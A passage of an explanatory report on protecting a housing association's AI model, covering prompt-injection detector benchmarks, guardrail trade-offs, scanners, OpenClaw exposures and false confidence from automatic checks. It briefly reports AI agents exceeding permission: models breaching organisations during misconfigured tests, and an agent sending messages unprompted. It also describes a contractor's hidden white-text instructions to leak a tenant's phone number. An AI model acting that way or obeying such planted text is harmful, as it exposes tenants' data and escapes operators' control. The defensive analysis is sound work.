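The table gives results for six detectors, with false alarms measured at each detector's normal threshold. For the last three columns, Liu adjusted the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts in that collection. BIPIA is an older collection of attacks hidden in emails, tables and programming answers.

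| Detector | Harmless texts flagged (AgentDojo) | Harmless tasks stopped (AgentDojo) | Attacks caught (AgentDojo) | Attacks caught (τ-bench) | Attacks caught (BIPIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
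| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard would have stopped more than half of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. In one, a banking tool returned "Password updated." and PIGuard gave it the highest possible attack score. If the association's filter did the same to "Booking added", the assistant might tell the tenant that the booking had failed when the plumber was already on his way.

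An operator who chose by BIPIA alone would pick PIGuard. Liu cites a 2025 comparison that used BIPIA and found PIGuard effective against indirect injection. But PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA examples, which probably explains much of its score. They had also trained it on most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. Inside the retailer's data, PIGuard detected these instructions no better than ones it had not been trained on. So a filter may miss an attack it was trained on when it appears in a different kind of document.

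The best detectors did well on both agent collections. Horizon-Labs' developers trained it on the kind of text agents read, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the three test collections, but Horizon-Labs caught only 37.7% of the BIPIA attacks. The two language models used as judges caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on agents but at most 15% of the BIPIA attacks.

All of the AgentDojo attacks try to make the agent take some action. The contractor's hidden line includes an instruction of this kind, to put the tenant's phone number in the booking note. But it also includes an instruction to recommend his firm, which would only change the assistant's answer, and the high AgentDojo scores don't show whether a detector would catch that. Liu's figures are also somewhat better than an operator should expect, because Liu set the thresholds using the same harmless texts as in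 the test, while an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the messages it will apply to.

### Commercial filters

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested filters from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, along with open-source tools and general language models. All five work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails and included its own in the test. The researchers rated each filter by its weighted F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and reflects both harmful prompts missed and harmless prompts blocked.

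| Filter | Advanced jailbreaks | Harmless prompts that look harmful | Ordinary ChatGPT prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 0.077 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.994 | 0.938 | 0.112 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.706 | 0.896 | 0.998 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.986 | 0.920 | 0.993 |

Azure let nearly all of the harmless prompts through but caught only about 4% of the jailbreaks. Bedrock caught the jailbreaks but also blocked about 94% of the ordinary ChatGPT prompts. Both percentages are converted from F1 scores. When every prompt in a collection belongs to one class, F1 ÷ (2 − F1) gives the share that the filter classified correctly. Bedrock may have blocked so many of the ChatGPT prompts because many of them ask the model to play a role, as jailbreaks often do.

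Enkrypt AI's filter appears to avoid both problems, but the company created the jailbreak collection itself. It also created a collection of very long attacks, on which its filter scored a perfect 1.000 and the next best tool scored 0.840. The results for Azure and Bedrock are less suspect, because each product did well on one measure and badly on another. But those results are more than a year old, and operators can adjust both products' settings.

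Filters also take time. Enkrypt AI's took about 0.05 seconds per message, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet took around eight seconds when asked to reason before judging. Newer models may be faster, but a tenant would notice a delay of several seconds before every reply.

Kuamr and colleagues conclude that any gain in security reduces usefulness or speed. That is plausible when adjusting the threshold of a single filter. It is less convincing when choosing between filters, because in Liu's test Horizon-Labs caught far more attacks on AgentDojo than PIGuard and had fewer false alarms.

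### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use fixed attacks, written without knowledge of the filter being tested, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits. *AutoPI* cites tests in which adaptive attacks got past most of twelve defences, which suggests that the real rates could be much lower.

If a filter catches 90% of attacks, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. Someone who learns from each refusal will probably do better. An attacker who knows which filter the association uses may also be able to prepare elsewhere, so that the association's logs show only the final attempt.

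Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, doubts that anyone can filter out prompt injection completely. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the centre, says this is because language models don't separate instructions from data. He doubts that anyone will ever prevent such attacks as reliably as database injection, and he is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a message in endless ways. He advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk. A language model may be the wrong tool for an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

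OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used security guidance, takes much the same position. Its 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the list's main advice is to assume an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions and to limit what the model can then do. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes a blunter version of this advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." In OWASP's announcement (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, also calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

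### The case for having a filter anyway

Neither organisation tells operators to do without filters. David C recommends making attacks harder and watching for failed attempts, since an attacker usually needs several tries. Many attackers also aren't targeting a housing association in particular. They copy a jailbreak from a website or run a script against thousands of chatbots, and move on when the attack fails.

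Filters are good at catching attacks like these. *GuardrailAgent* detected every attempt that used either of two well-known jailbreak templates, though partly by comparing messages with known attacks. The best detectors in Liu's test caught most of the fixed attacks on agents and raised few false alarms.

A filter also adds to the model's own resistance. If 3% of attacks succeed against the model alone, a filter that independently blocks 90% of them cuts an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts from 78% to 14%. That is a large improvement for little money against a careless attacker. The improvement would be smaller against someone who looks for attacks that get past both the model and the filter.

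OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public sources, according to Invicti, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten if the ranking had used only those incidents. It came first because practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking. OWASP says the incident count is low because security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

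If that explanation is right, defences work reasonably well in practice. But these teams use many defences besides filters, and most small operators have no such team. The low count could also mean that victims don't notice the attacks or don't report them. If the contractor's white text won him a few extra boiler jobs, probably nobody at the association would report it to a vulnerability database.

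### Changes after installation

A filter may become less accurate over time even if nobody changes it, because its error rates depend on the text it reads, and that text changes. The evidence comes mostly from comparing different collections of text, since these tests don't follow one installation over time, but the differences are large. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that LLM Guard, an open-source filter, caught none of a set of difficult injections when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms, and only 0.3% of them when it allowed 5%.

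A guardrail can wrongly block more content when the assistant is given new kinds of documents or tools. In Liu's test, ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 1.2% of business emails, 30% of the texts that tools returned in AgentDojo and 67% of those in τ-bench. Suppose the association first lets its assistant read correspondence, then connects it to the contractors' calendar six months later. A filter that rarely blocked letters might then block a third of the bookings.

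How people use the assistant can also change. If someone sends tenants fake rent demands, many tenants will ask the assistant about fraud, passwords and suspicious links on the same day. A filter that reacts to those words will block more legitimate messages just when tenants most need an answer. New tenants might also write in another language, such as Polish or Urdu. Liu's test material is in English, so its results don't show how well a detector would handle their messages.

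When the supplier replaces the model behind the assistant, a filter that checks replies has to classify text in a different style. The new model may also follow hidden instructions that the old one ignored, so missed attacks could do more harm even if the filter misses no more of them than before.

Updating a filter can improve detection on some texts and worsen it on others. Meta's Prompt Guard 1 wrongly flagged 32% of the harmless texts in the AgentDojo benchmark, while the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6%. With false alarms held at 1%, the share of attacks caught rose from 9.5% to 69.4% in AgentDojo but fell from 36.0% to 10.4% in another benchmark, BIPIA. An operator whose documents resemble those in BIPIA would have lost protection by installing the newer version.

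Liu recommends testing a detector on the agent's own data. The office manager could do part of this without security training by saving 200 legitimate messages and documents, replacing the names, and running them through the filter after every change. The set should include items the filter might block by mistake, such as a report of a gas leak, a complaint about a neighbour's threat and a page from a boiler manual. If the filter blocked four items in March and 15 in September, its behaviour has changed. Even if it blocks none, the true rate of over-blocking could be as high as 1.5%, or about 150 messages in 10,000. Testing with legitimate messages can't reveal missed attacks, so she would still have to rerun the scanner.

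## What must the operator still know?

Testing a filter on ordinary messages takes no security training. Other parts of running the assistant are harder for the office manager, and a few would be even harder for a security expert who had never worked at the association.

The operator still needs to know which of the organisation's data are sensitive, who may see them and which mistakes would do the most damage. The operator also needs to know enough about security to work out what an attacker would want and how they might get it, and enough about measurement to understand what a score does and doesn't show.

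### The work in order

The table goes through the steps for the housing association's assistant.

| Step | What a tool can do | What the association must supply | Main knowledge needed | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | Turn a description into tailored attacks | A list of its files, tools and users | Organisation, security | The scan never touches the calendar |
| Choose what to scan | Run a standard set of attacks | What a neighbour or contractor might want | Security, organisation | The scan covers malware but not arrears |
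| Write the policy | Draft rules and check their form | Who may see what, with exceptions | Organisation | A tenant's carer can't report a leak |
| Set thresholds | Count the messages blocked at each setting | How bad each kind of mistake is | Measurement, organisation | The filter stops reports of gas |
| Rank findings | Sort them by general severity | What each one would expose here | Security, organisation | She fixes a rude poem before a leak of phone numbers |
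| Grant permissions | List what an account can open, and enforce limits | What the job requires | Organisation, security | The assistant can cancel anyone's booking |
| Handle an incident | Raise an alert, keep logs, cut off access | Who decides, and whom to tell | Organisation, security | Nobody acts until Monday |
| Retest | Repeat the scan on schedule | News of changes, and a fair comparison | Measurement, organisation | An old score stands for a new system |

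Scanners differ greatly in how much they require of the user in the first two steps. In the 2024 comparison by Brokman and colleagues, Giskard needed only a description in ordinary language. When the researchers described an assistant that organises workshops, Giskard generated attacks to suit it and produced a readable web page with the failed cases sorted by type. PyRIT let users rewrite the instructions for both the attacking model and the judging model, but this required "significant prompt engineering". CyberSecEval, which mainly tests models that write code, came with ready-made tests, and adding to them required expertise in both cybersecurity and AI. Garak also used a large ready-made set, so it required little of the user but couldn't adapt its attacks to a particular organisation.

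Those demands may have eased since the comparison was made. It used version 0.9 of garak, for example, and version 0.17 came out in September 2026. A newer version can make tailored tests easier to set up, but somebody still has to supply information about the system.

Brokman and colleagues recommend broad, ready-made scanners for large companies that use AI in many departments, and customisable ones for firms with a single product. The housing association has only one assistant, so by this advice it needs a customisable scanner, which can demand more skill. Giskard was the exception among the four scanners.

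Even a description that is easy to write can leave out facts the scanner needs. The office manager might write, "It answers tenants' questions about repairs." That is accurate, but it gives the scanner no reason to try white text in a quotation. A more useful description would add that the assistant reads whatever contractors send in and can write to their calendar. She knows both facts but may not realise they matter for security. A good scanner could ask her directly whether outsiders can add material to the files, and what the assistant can change or send.

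Describing the assistant correctly doesn't guarantee a correct test either. Giskard wrongly required a refusal to include a way of reporting problems, even though its instructions already described an assistant that worked without any external mechanisms.

The policy depends almost entirely on knowledge of the organisation. TechTarget's *How to build AI security guardrails without blocking innovation*, a guide for security chiefs, recommends appointing one person with authority over AI and classifying data before any of it enters a model. In a large company, this may take months of asking every department what data it holds. In an organisation with 30 staff, the office manager may already know most of the answers, including which tenants have a carer or social worker who phones for them. She must still write those exceptions down, because software that drafts rules can omit a condition even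 when the sentence it works from includes it.

Setting a threshold is in large part a choice between harms. Imagine that a strict setting would miss two attacks a year and wrongly block 300 messages, while a looser one would miss six attacks and wrongly block 40. The strict setting stops four more attacks but wrongly blocks 260 more messages, so it is better only if one missed attack is worse than 65 wrongly blocked messages. Software can do this arithmetic if somebody has measured both kinds of error on suitable text. The manager can then decide whether she would rather risk one leaked phone number or tell 65 tenants to ring the office.

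Operators also need more than a severity label to rank findings. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps. It can read files, run commands and use online services. According to its creator, Peter Steinberger, the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026 and closed 746 of them as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 labelled critical. Some reports were about the agent running commands, which is one of its intended functions. Steinberger has an interest in dismissing complaints, but his point about labels is sound, because nobody can tell whether a behaviour is a fault without knowing what the system is supposed to do.

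Similarly, a scanner might report that the housing association's assistant disclosed a tenant's address. This would be a serious leak if the assistant told a stranger, but normal service if it told the plumber on his way there.

Whoever sets the assistant's permissions must know what the job involves on an ordinary day and on a bad one. A limit of ten bookings a night might be sensible for most of the year but too low after a hard frost, when pipes burst all over the estate. When an alert shows that the assistant has made 40 bookings since midnight, the manager needs the same knowledge to work out whether the cause is an attack or the weather. If it is an attack, she also needs security knowledge to decide which passwords to change and which logs to keep.

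Retesting is easy to schedule, and software can detect a new folder or tool. It is less likely to detect that a contractor whose contract ended in June still has a working login, unless someone updates the list of contractors.

### Which knowledge can software replace?

A vendor can't supply what the association knows about its own tenants. Software can help organise that knowledge, for instance by flagging files that look like medical letters, but somebody at the association has to decide whether a tenant's daughter may read them. A security consultant would have to ask the office manager the same question. The strongest argument for giving non-experts a central part in the work is that they often know the organisation better than any specialist.

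They don't know everything, though. Perhaps nobody at the association remembers what is in the 2019 correspondence folder, and a manager may know how permissions are supposed to work but not how the drive is actually set up. An automatic inventory can show her the drive's actual permissions.

Much general security knowledge is easy to package, because known attacks and standard precautions are largely the same for every customer. A supplier can pay experts once and send the results to thousands of operators. But standard attacks don't cover what someone would want from this particular organisation, such as a list of homes where the tenant is away for a month. A tool could find this out by asking the manager plain questions, such as who would gain from seeing each type of file.

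Measurement seems the easiest to automate, because the formulas are the same everywhere. A dashboard could show "up to 3%" beside a clean scan of 100 independent attempts, or use the association's message count to predict how many false alarms it will get each week. The manager wouldn't need to know statistics. But the supplier would first have to measure its own evaluators' error rates and publish them, and it has little commercial reason to publish them.

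Automation can reduce the skill operators need, but much of the benefit depends on tools that prompt them with good questions and show how uncertain their results are.

### What a non-expert's request produces

Someone without security knowledge may not notice when a task calls for it. The office manager might ask a chatbot to write a short program that emails the tenants listed in a spreadsheet, and be satisfied when the emails arrive.

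In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) studied programs of this sort. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to write three programs each: one to collect prices from a website, one to email a list of people, and one to sort new files into folders. They gave all three models the same requests and ran each request once per model, since a non-expert would probably use the first version that worked. All nine programs worked.

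The researchers then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, review each program for common security weaknesses and list no more than five. It reported 45, which they merged into 17 types. Nine types appeared in code from all three models. In the email programs, for example, someone who controlled a spreadsheet entry could use it to alter or redirect a message. Any tenant could try this if tenants typed their own names into a web form that filled the association's spreadsheet.

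These results support a narrower conclusion than Kahn and Hastings's claim that every program contained exploitable vulnerabilities, because nobody confirmed the findings by hand or tried to exploit them. The reviewer also listed exactly five weaknesses, the limit, for each of the nine programs, so the total doesn't show how many there were. The programs may have had more, or the reviewer may have filled its list with minor points (one of the 17 types is code that never runs).

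The limit also weakens the comparison between models. Each model had three programs and exactly 15 findings before merging, so the final counts of 13 types for ChatGPT, 14 for Copilot and 12 for Gemini were bound to be fairly close. The overlap in types is better evidence that the models make similar mistakes.

The requests were also probably not typical of non-experts. They specified a version of the Python programming language, and one named two software libraries and asked for "a target CSS selector". An office manager would probably write a much vaguer request and might get a different program.

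Kahn and Hastings put the probability that a non-expert would spot one of the flaws at "effectively zero", but they infer this from two earlier studies, because no users took part in their own. Zi and colleagues found that beginning students understood code written by a language model only 32% of the time. Feldman and Anderson studied how people without programming experience write requests for code, and found that requests that had worked once worked only 42% of the time when the researchers submitted them again.

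People who struggle to understand a program may also miss its security flaws, but they can ask a model to look for them. Kahn and Hastings got their list of flaws by asking a model, in one plain sentence, to review the file and explain any common vulnerabilities. An office manager could type the same sentence, but she would have to know that a review was worth requesting and then judge which of the five reported flaws mattered. She couldn't rely on the model to repair them, since other researchers cited by Kahn and Hastings found that models managed this about half the time.

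Neither of the earlier studies gave people a scanner or a guardrail generator, so they are only indirect evidence about how well non-experts would write an access policy or interpret a scan. Encouragingly, Feldman and Anderson reported that even a little training in computer science improved people's requests and the resulting code. A few hours of training might also help an office manager, though she needs different skills.

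### Mistakes outside a model scanner's view

A scan of a model can't show whether the computer that runs the agent is secure. The agent OpenClaw became the best-known example in early 2026, when it spread far beyond the programmers who first used it.

Users manage OpenClaw through a web control page. Censys, which maps the public internet, found 21,639 of these pages on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier (*OpenClaw in the Wild*). The security firm Bitsight saw more than 30,000 installations between 27 January and 8 February, and Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, calls it "remarkably easy" to expose one. Another firm, SecurityScorecard, counted over 40,000, according to Techzine. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, reports that the number had reached about 500,000 by late March, and that attackers could directly take over more than 15,000 of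 these by known methods.

These totals come from different dates and search methods, and a visible page isn't necessarily open. Censys found that most pages required an access token, which works like a password. *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident database, reports that over 1,800 installations leaked credentials and other sensitive data, though an AI system wrote the summary. The credentials included API keys, which programs use to access paid services.

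Security companies disagreed about OpenClaw's default setting. According to Censys, the control page was reachable only from the user's own computer unless someone changed the setting. SecurityScorecard found that OpenClaw accepted connections from every network by default, as Techzine and SiliconANGLE (2026) report. The office manager couldn't be expected to settle the question by reading about it. She could test it by trying to open the page from a phone on mobile data, but only if she knew that the page existed and what its address would be from outside her network.

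Operators needed to install updates even if they had chosen the right setting. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that affected even installations reachable only from the user's computer. If the user opened a malicious web page, the page could steal the access token through the browser, turn off safety controls and run commands. The developers fixed the flaw in late January, but SiliconANGLE reported in February that only a minority of the exposed installations had the latest version.

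A scanner that sends hostile prompts to the underlying model would give the same score whether the control page was open or closed. A tool that checks software versions, as Tencent's does, could find the missing update. Finding the other mistakes requires checking the network, the stored keys and the permissions.

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, give a rough idea of how common the different problems are. They identified 521 weaknesses in 162 security-related Reddit posts about OpenClaw and 180 reports in the project's issue tracker. Faulty access control made up 35.3% of these and exposure of sensitive data 18.4%. Injection, which includes ordinary programming flaws as well as prompt injection, made up 16.7%. Gaps in monitoring, such as missing logs, made up 3.5%.

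These are shares of reported weaknesses, and the researchers didn't verify that each was exploitable. People may also notice an open control page more easily than a successful prompt injection. Even so, an operator who checks only how the model responds to hostile prompts would probably miss most of the problems on this list.

Some reported problems involved no attacker. One user's agent got stuck repeating a failed task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for. Another user connected OpenClaw to two messaging services and complained that it sent messages without permission, including on Instagram.

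Akhond and colleagues also collected 543 pieces of advice from Reddit users. The most common was to restrict what the agent can access (27%), followed by isolating it from the rest of the computer (17%). The advice is sensible, but much of it assumes technical knowledge. One user recommends a "Docker container with read-only permissions", which means running the agent in a closed-off part of the computer where it can't change files. An office manager would need somebody to set that up.

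### Advice and automatic checks for OpenClaw users

OpenClaw includes an audit command that inspects the installation's settings. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the same finding can be a warning or critical depending on whether outsiders can reach the agent. The documentation also recommends an order for dealing with findings, starting with any agent that is open to other people and can use tools. The severity ratings and recommended order give a non-expert some of the security knowledge needed to rank findings.

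The audit can repair some faults, such as a settings folder that other users of the computer can change. It can't update the software that OpenClaw runs on, and it doesn't replace leaked keys or turn off tools that the agent shouldn't have. An operator can suppress findings that she has decided to accept. This is useful if she understands them, but if she doesn't, she may suppress a warning just to clear the list.

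In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) provide a seven-step guide for people without technical training and an add-on that automates key settings. They say this demonstrates that non-technical users can help to reduce the risks, but they didn't test the guide or the add-on on any users and leave such studies to future work.

Some steps require more judgement than others. Paying for the AI service in advance is the easiest, because the service stops when the money runs out, even if the user never learns why the agent kept running. Updates are harder because users have to read the release notes to tell security fixes from other new versions. They should install security fixes at once but wait three to five days before installing the others.

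For add-ons, Zheng and colleagues recommend the official store and an automatic checker. Yet they also cite a study of 67,453 add-ons submitted to that store, in which only 0.69% of the add-ons flagged by at least one of three scanners were flagged by all three. The results differ partly because the scanners look for different things, but a user who relies on one will miss much of what the others would report. The guide therefore tells users to reject add-ons that request access they don't need, such as a timer that requests camera access, and most non-experts could do this.

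OpenClaw's creator writes that he built the program for one trusted person per agent. This is the most important fact for the housing association, and no scan or audit would normally reveal it before the association chose a product. People who share an agent also share its access to files and tools, so an assistant that serves 900 households from one set of files is close to the opposite of the intended use. The creator advises companies to give each group its own agent and credentials, and to turn on the sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. The sandbox was still off by default in version 2.0, released in August 2026.

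Specialists also make mistakes when isolating tests from real systems. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic has far more expertise than a housing association, so even a trained office manager could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale, such as connecting a scanner to the real calendar instead of a copy.

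## Does automatic protection create false confidence?

False confidence is a belief, caused by a protective tool or its report, that a system is safer than it is. It could leave an operator worse off than having no tool at all. An office manager who thinks her AI assistant is vulnerable will probably keep it away from anything important, but she may become less careful if a tool rates it safe.

The argument that automatic protection creates false confidence has four steps. The tool reports that the system is safe. The operator can't check the report. She therefore relaxes other precautions or gives the system riskier work. The extra exposure then does more harm than the tool prevents. If any step fails, the conclusion doesn't follow, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

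Automatic protection can make people less careful in several ways. Suppose a scan of the housing association's assistant reports no successful attacks. If the manager then sees a neighbour's phone number in a reply and assumes it is harmless because the scan was clean, she shows automation bias, which means trusting a machine's result over other evidence. If she stops reading the logs, that is complacency. She might also let the assistant cancel bookings as well as add them, which would be risk compensation, or taking more risk because one feels protected. Finally, she may notice a problem and do nothing because she believes security is now the supplier's job.

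### The Lovable scan

Lovable builds websites and apps from requests in ordinary language. Many of these apps keep their data with another company, Supabase, and each visitor's browser queries the database directly. Row-level security protects the data through rules in the database that decide which rows each visitor may read or change. If each row held one tenant's rent account, such a rule would do the same job as the line of code that checks whether the person asking owns the record.

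In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who works for Lovable's competitor Replit, found that he could read the email addresses of about 500 users of Linkable, a site built with Lovable. He only had to alter a request that his browser sent to the database. The next day, he and a colleague ran a script on the home pages of 1,645 apps from Lovable's showcase. Palmer reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) that 170 of them (10.3%) had inadequate database access rules, and that the exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and access keys for paid services.

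Lovable released a security scan on 24 April. According to Palmer, it checks only whether an access rule exists, "not its correctness". A rule that lets everybody read everything would pass.

A month later, Palmer tested Linkable again. Its rules now seemed to work for requests from logged-in users. But when he deleted the part of the request that identified him as logged in, he could read all the data and add a record that marked him as having paid. Linkable had at least one rule by then, so the scan would have passed the site if Palmer is right about the scan. But he doesn't publish a scan result for Linkable or any other app. His findings on the 170 apps don't include one either, because he found those apps a month before the scan existed.

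In its public reply, Lovable neither confirmed nor denied Palmer's description of how the scan worked. The company said that it was "not yet where we want to be in terms of security" and would keep improving, according to Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*. The description therefore comes from a competitor's employee, although he explains his tests in detail and another engineer independently extracted home addresses and personal debts from Lovable sites in April.

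The first two steps of the argument fit this case well. In April, Lovable had told customers that what they built was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", and that Lovable would help them keep their apps secure even if they knew nothing about security. Customers without that knowledge can't check whether a database rule works. In the same series of posts, Lovable recommended a human security review for sensitive data, so a careful reader would have had some warning.

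A customer could also have concluded that Lovable had taken over responsibility for protecting the app's data. But Lovable says each customer accepts that responsibility, and it disputes the official record of the vulnerability on that ground, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a Spanish public database of vulnerabilities.

The third step is undocumented, because neither Palmer nor Albergotti reports what customers believed after a clean scan, or whether anyone published an app they would otherwise have held back. The apps were leaking before the scan existed, so the scan can't have caused the original problem. The problem also isn't limited to Lovable. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) describes a search by the security firm Red Access, which found about 5,000 publicly accessible items containing sensitive corporate data. People had built them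 with tools from four companies, including Lovable and Replit.

### Accepting the verdict, or no longer looking

The evidence that people rely too much on automatic warnings comes largely from aviation. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes one of the early experiments. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft by tracking a target, watching four gauges and pressing a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an automatic aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

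The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the recommendation an average of 3.92 times. The missed events look like complacency, and the wrong actions look like automation bias.

On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can apparently rely on a tool they don't particularly trust, so asking an office manager how much she trusts her scanner may not reveal how much she depends on it.

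The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the aid would stop being useful if it failed on about one event in five. That threshold is rough, because people would probably rely less on an aid that failed so often, and it doesn't transfer directly to a scanner. But the results show how a tool can cause new mistakes and still improve accuracy overall.

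Experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

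The researchers planted the errors, so these figures don't show how often real products mislead doctors. But they suggest that a few months without trouble could make the office manager more likely to accept a bad verdict later. The review also raises the untested possibility that generative AI worsens automation bias because its fluent language conveys more confidence than the result deserves. If so, the plain-language explanations that help non-experts read a scan could also lead them to trust it too much.

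The students could check a gauge that was always right, and a radiologist can study the image. An operator who sees only "no successful attacks" on a dashboard has nothing else to check, so the second step of the argument is probably stronger for her than for the people in these experiments.

Complacency has also appeared in security work. *From Preventive to Reactive (2026)*, a study of programmers who use AI coding assistants, cites earlier research in which people lost their sense of control and awareness as automation made security processes less visible. It reports the same tension among the programmers it studied.

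### Taking more risk

Automation bias and complacency make an operator less likely to notice a problem, while risk compensation can lead the operator to create one by changing what the system is allowed to do.

The idea became famous in 1975, when the economist Sam Peltzman studied American standards for car safety features such as seat belts. He concluded that the standards had no effect on overall deaths because drivers used the added safety to drive more aggressively. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on drugs that prevent HIV infection, states that later research proved his results wrong.

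The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger version called risk homeostasis, which holds that everyone has a target level of risk and takes more risk whenever life becomes safer than that. Renaud and Warkentin (2017), in *Risk homeostasis in information security*, describe a bitter dispute over this theory, which two critics compared to the belief that the earth is flat. One researcher found that drivers with seat belts followed other cars more closely, but two other teams looked for riskier driving and didn't find it.

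The difference between the two ideas matters for the fourth step. If people always returned to a fixed level of risk, no security tool could make them safer. But compensation can be partial. If an operator loses half of the added safety by taking more risks, the tool still helps. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, separates the two ideas and finds that compensation was at most partial.

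Masks gave researchers an unusual chance to test risk compensation on a large scale, and the results conflict. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data and found that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home after an order to wear masks. The study could not establish whether transmission rose or fell as a result. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against compensation. People kept less distance when someone wore a mask in ten of 13 laboratory experiments, but they kept the same distance or more in five of six field experiments. Laboratory results on risk-taking may therefore be a poor guide to how an office manager behaves at work.

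Antivirus software is a closer comparison, because it too promises automatic protection to people who can't check it. Jardine (2020), in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, surveyed 1,072 people and found that users of commercial antivirus software were more likely than others to report a security incident in the past year. The difference shrank by about seven percentage points with each year of use. Jardine takes this as tentative evidence of risk compensation that wears off.

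Other possible explanations are that people buy antivirus software because they have been infected, and that the software reveals incidents other people never notice. Jardine adjusted for both, but researchers can rarely rule them out with survey data. *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior* (Pearman, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) combined a survey of 249 people with observations of more than 200 Windows computers. Antivirus users were somewhat more likely to delay or switch off updates, but these differences could have been due to chance. They were significantly more likely to have had a virus in the past. One user wrote about liking to "poke around on the Internet" and needing something to clean up afterwards, which sounds like someone who already took risks and bought protection because of them.

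The general evidence gives some idea of when operators might compensate, but it doesn't show that they will. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs (2024)* summarises a review by Hedlund, who concluded that compensation depends on whether people can see the safety measure, how much they think it helps, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and whether they control the situation.

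All four conditions could apply to the office manager. She sees the dashboard, the supplier tells her in its advertising that the tool works, a more capable assistant would save her hours every week, and she sets its permissions herself. A filter that a cloud provider runs in the background, without a score or a certificate, would meet fewer of these conditions, so it might cause less compensation even if it stopped the same attacks.

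### What happened to programmers' confidence

The best-known experiment on AI, security and confidence is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), in which 47 students and professionals worked on security-related programming tasks. Those who had an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant used Codex, an early OpenAI model that is long out of date.

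Other experiments from that period were less alarming. Sandoval and colleagues studied 58 students and found that help from Codex increased critical security bugs by at most 10%. Asare and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot made code more secure on a harder problem and had no significant effect on an easier one.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) report a more recent test in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. They gave 44 professional programmers two tasks each, one with Copilot and one without. One task was to write a program that opens a secure connection to a server, and the other was to write one that counts the unread messages in a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. The researchers told everyone that they would judge the code for security.

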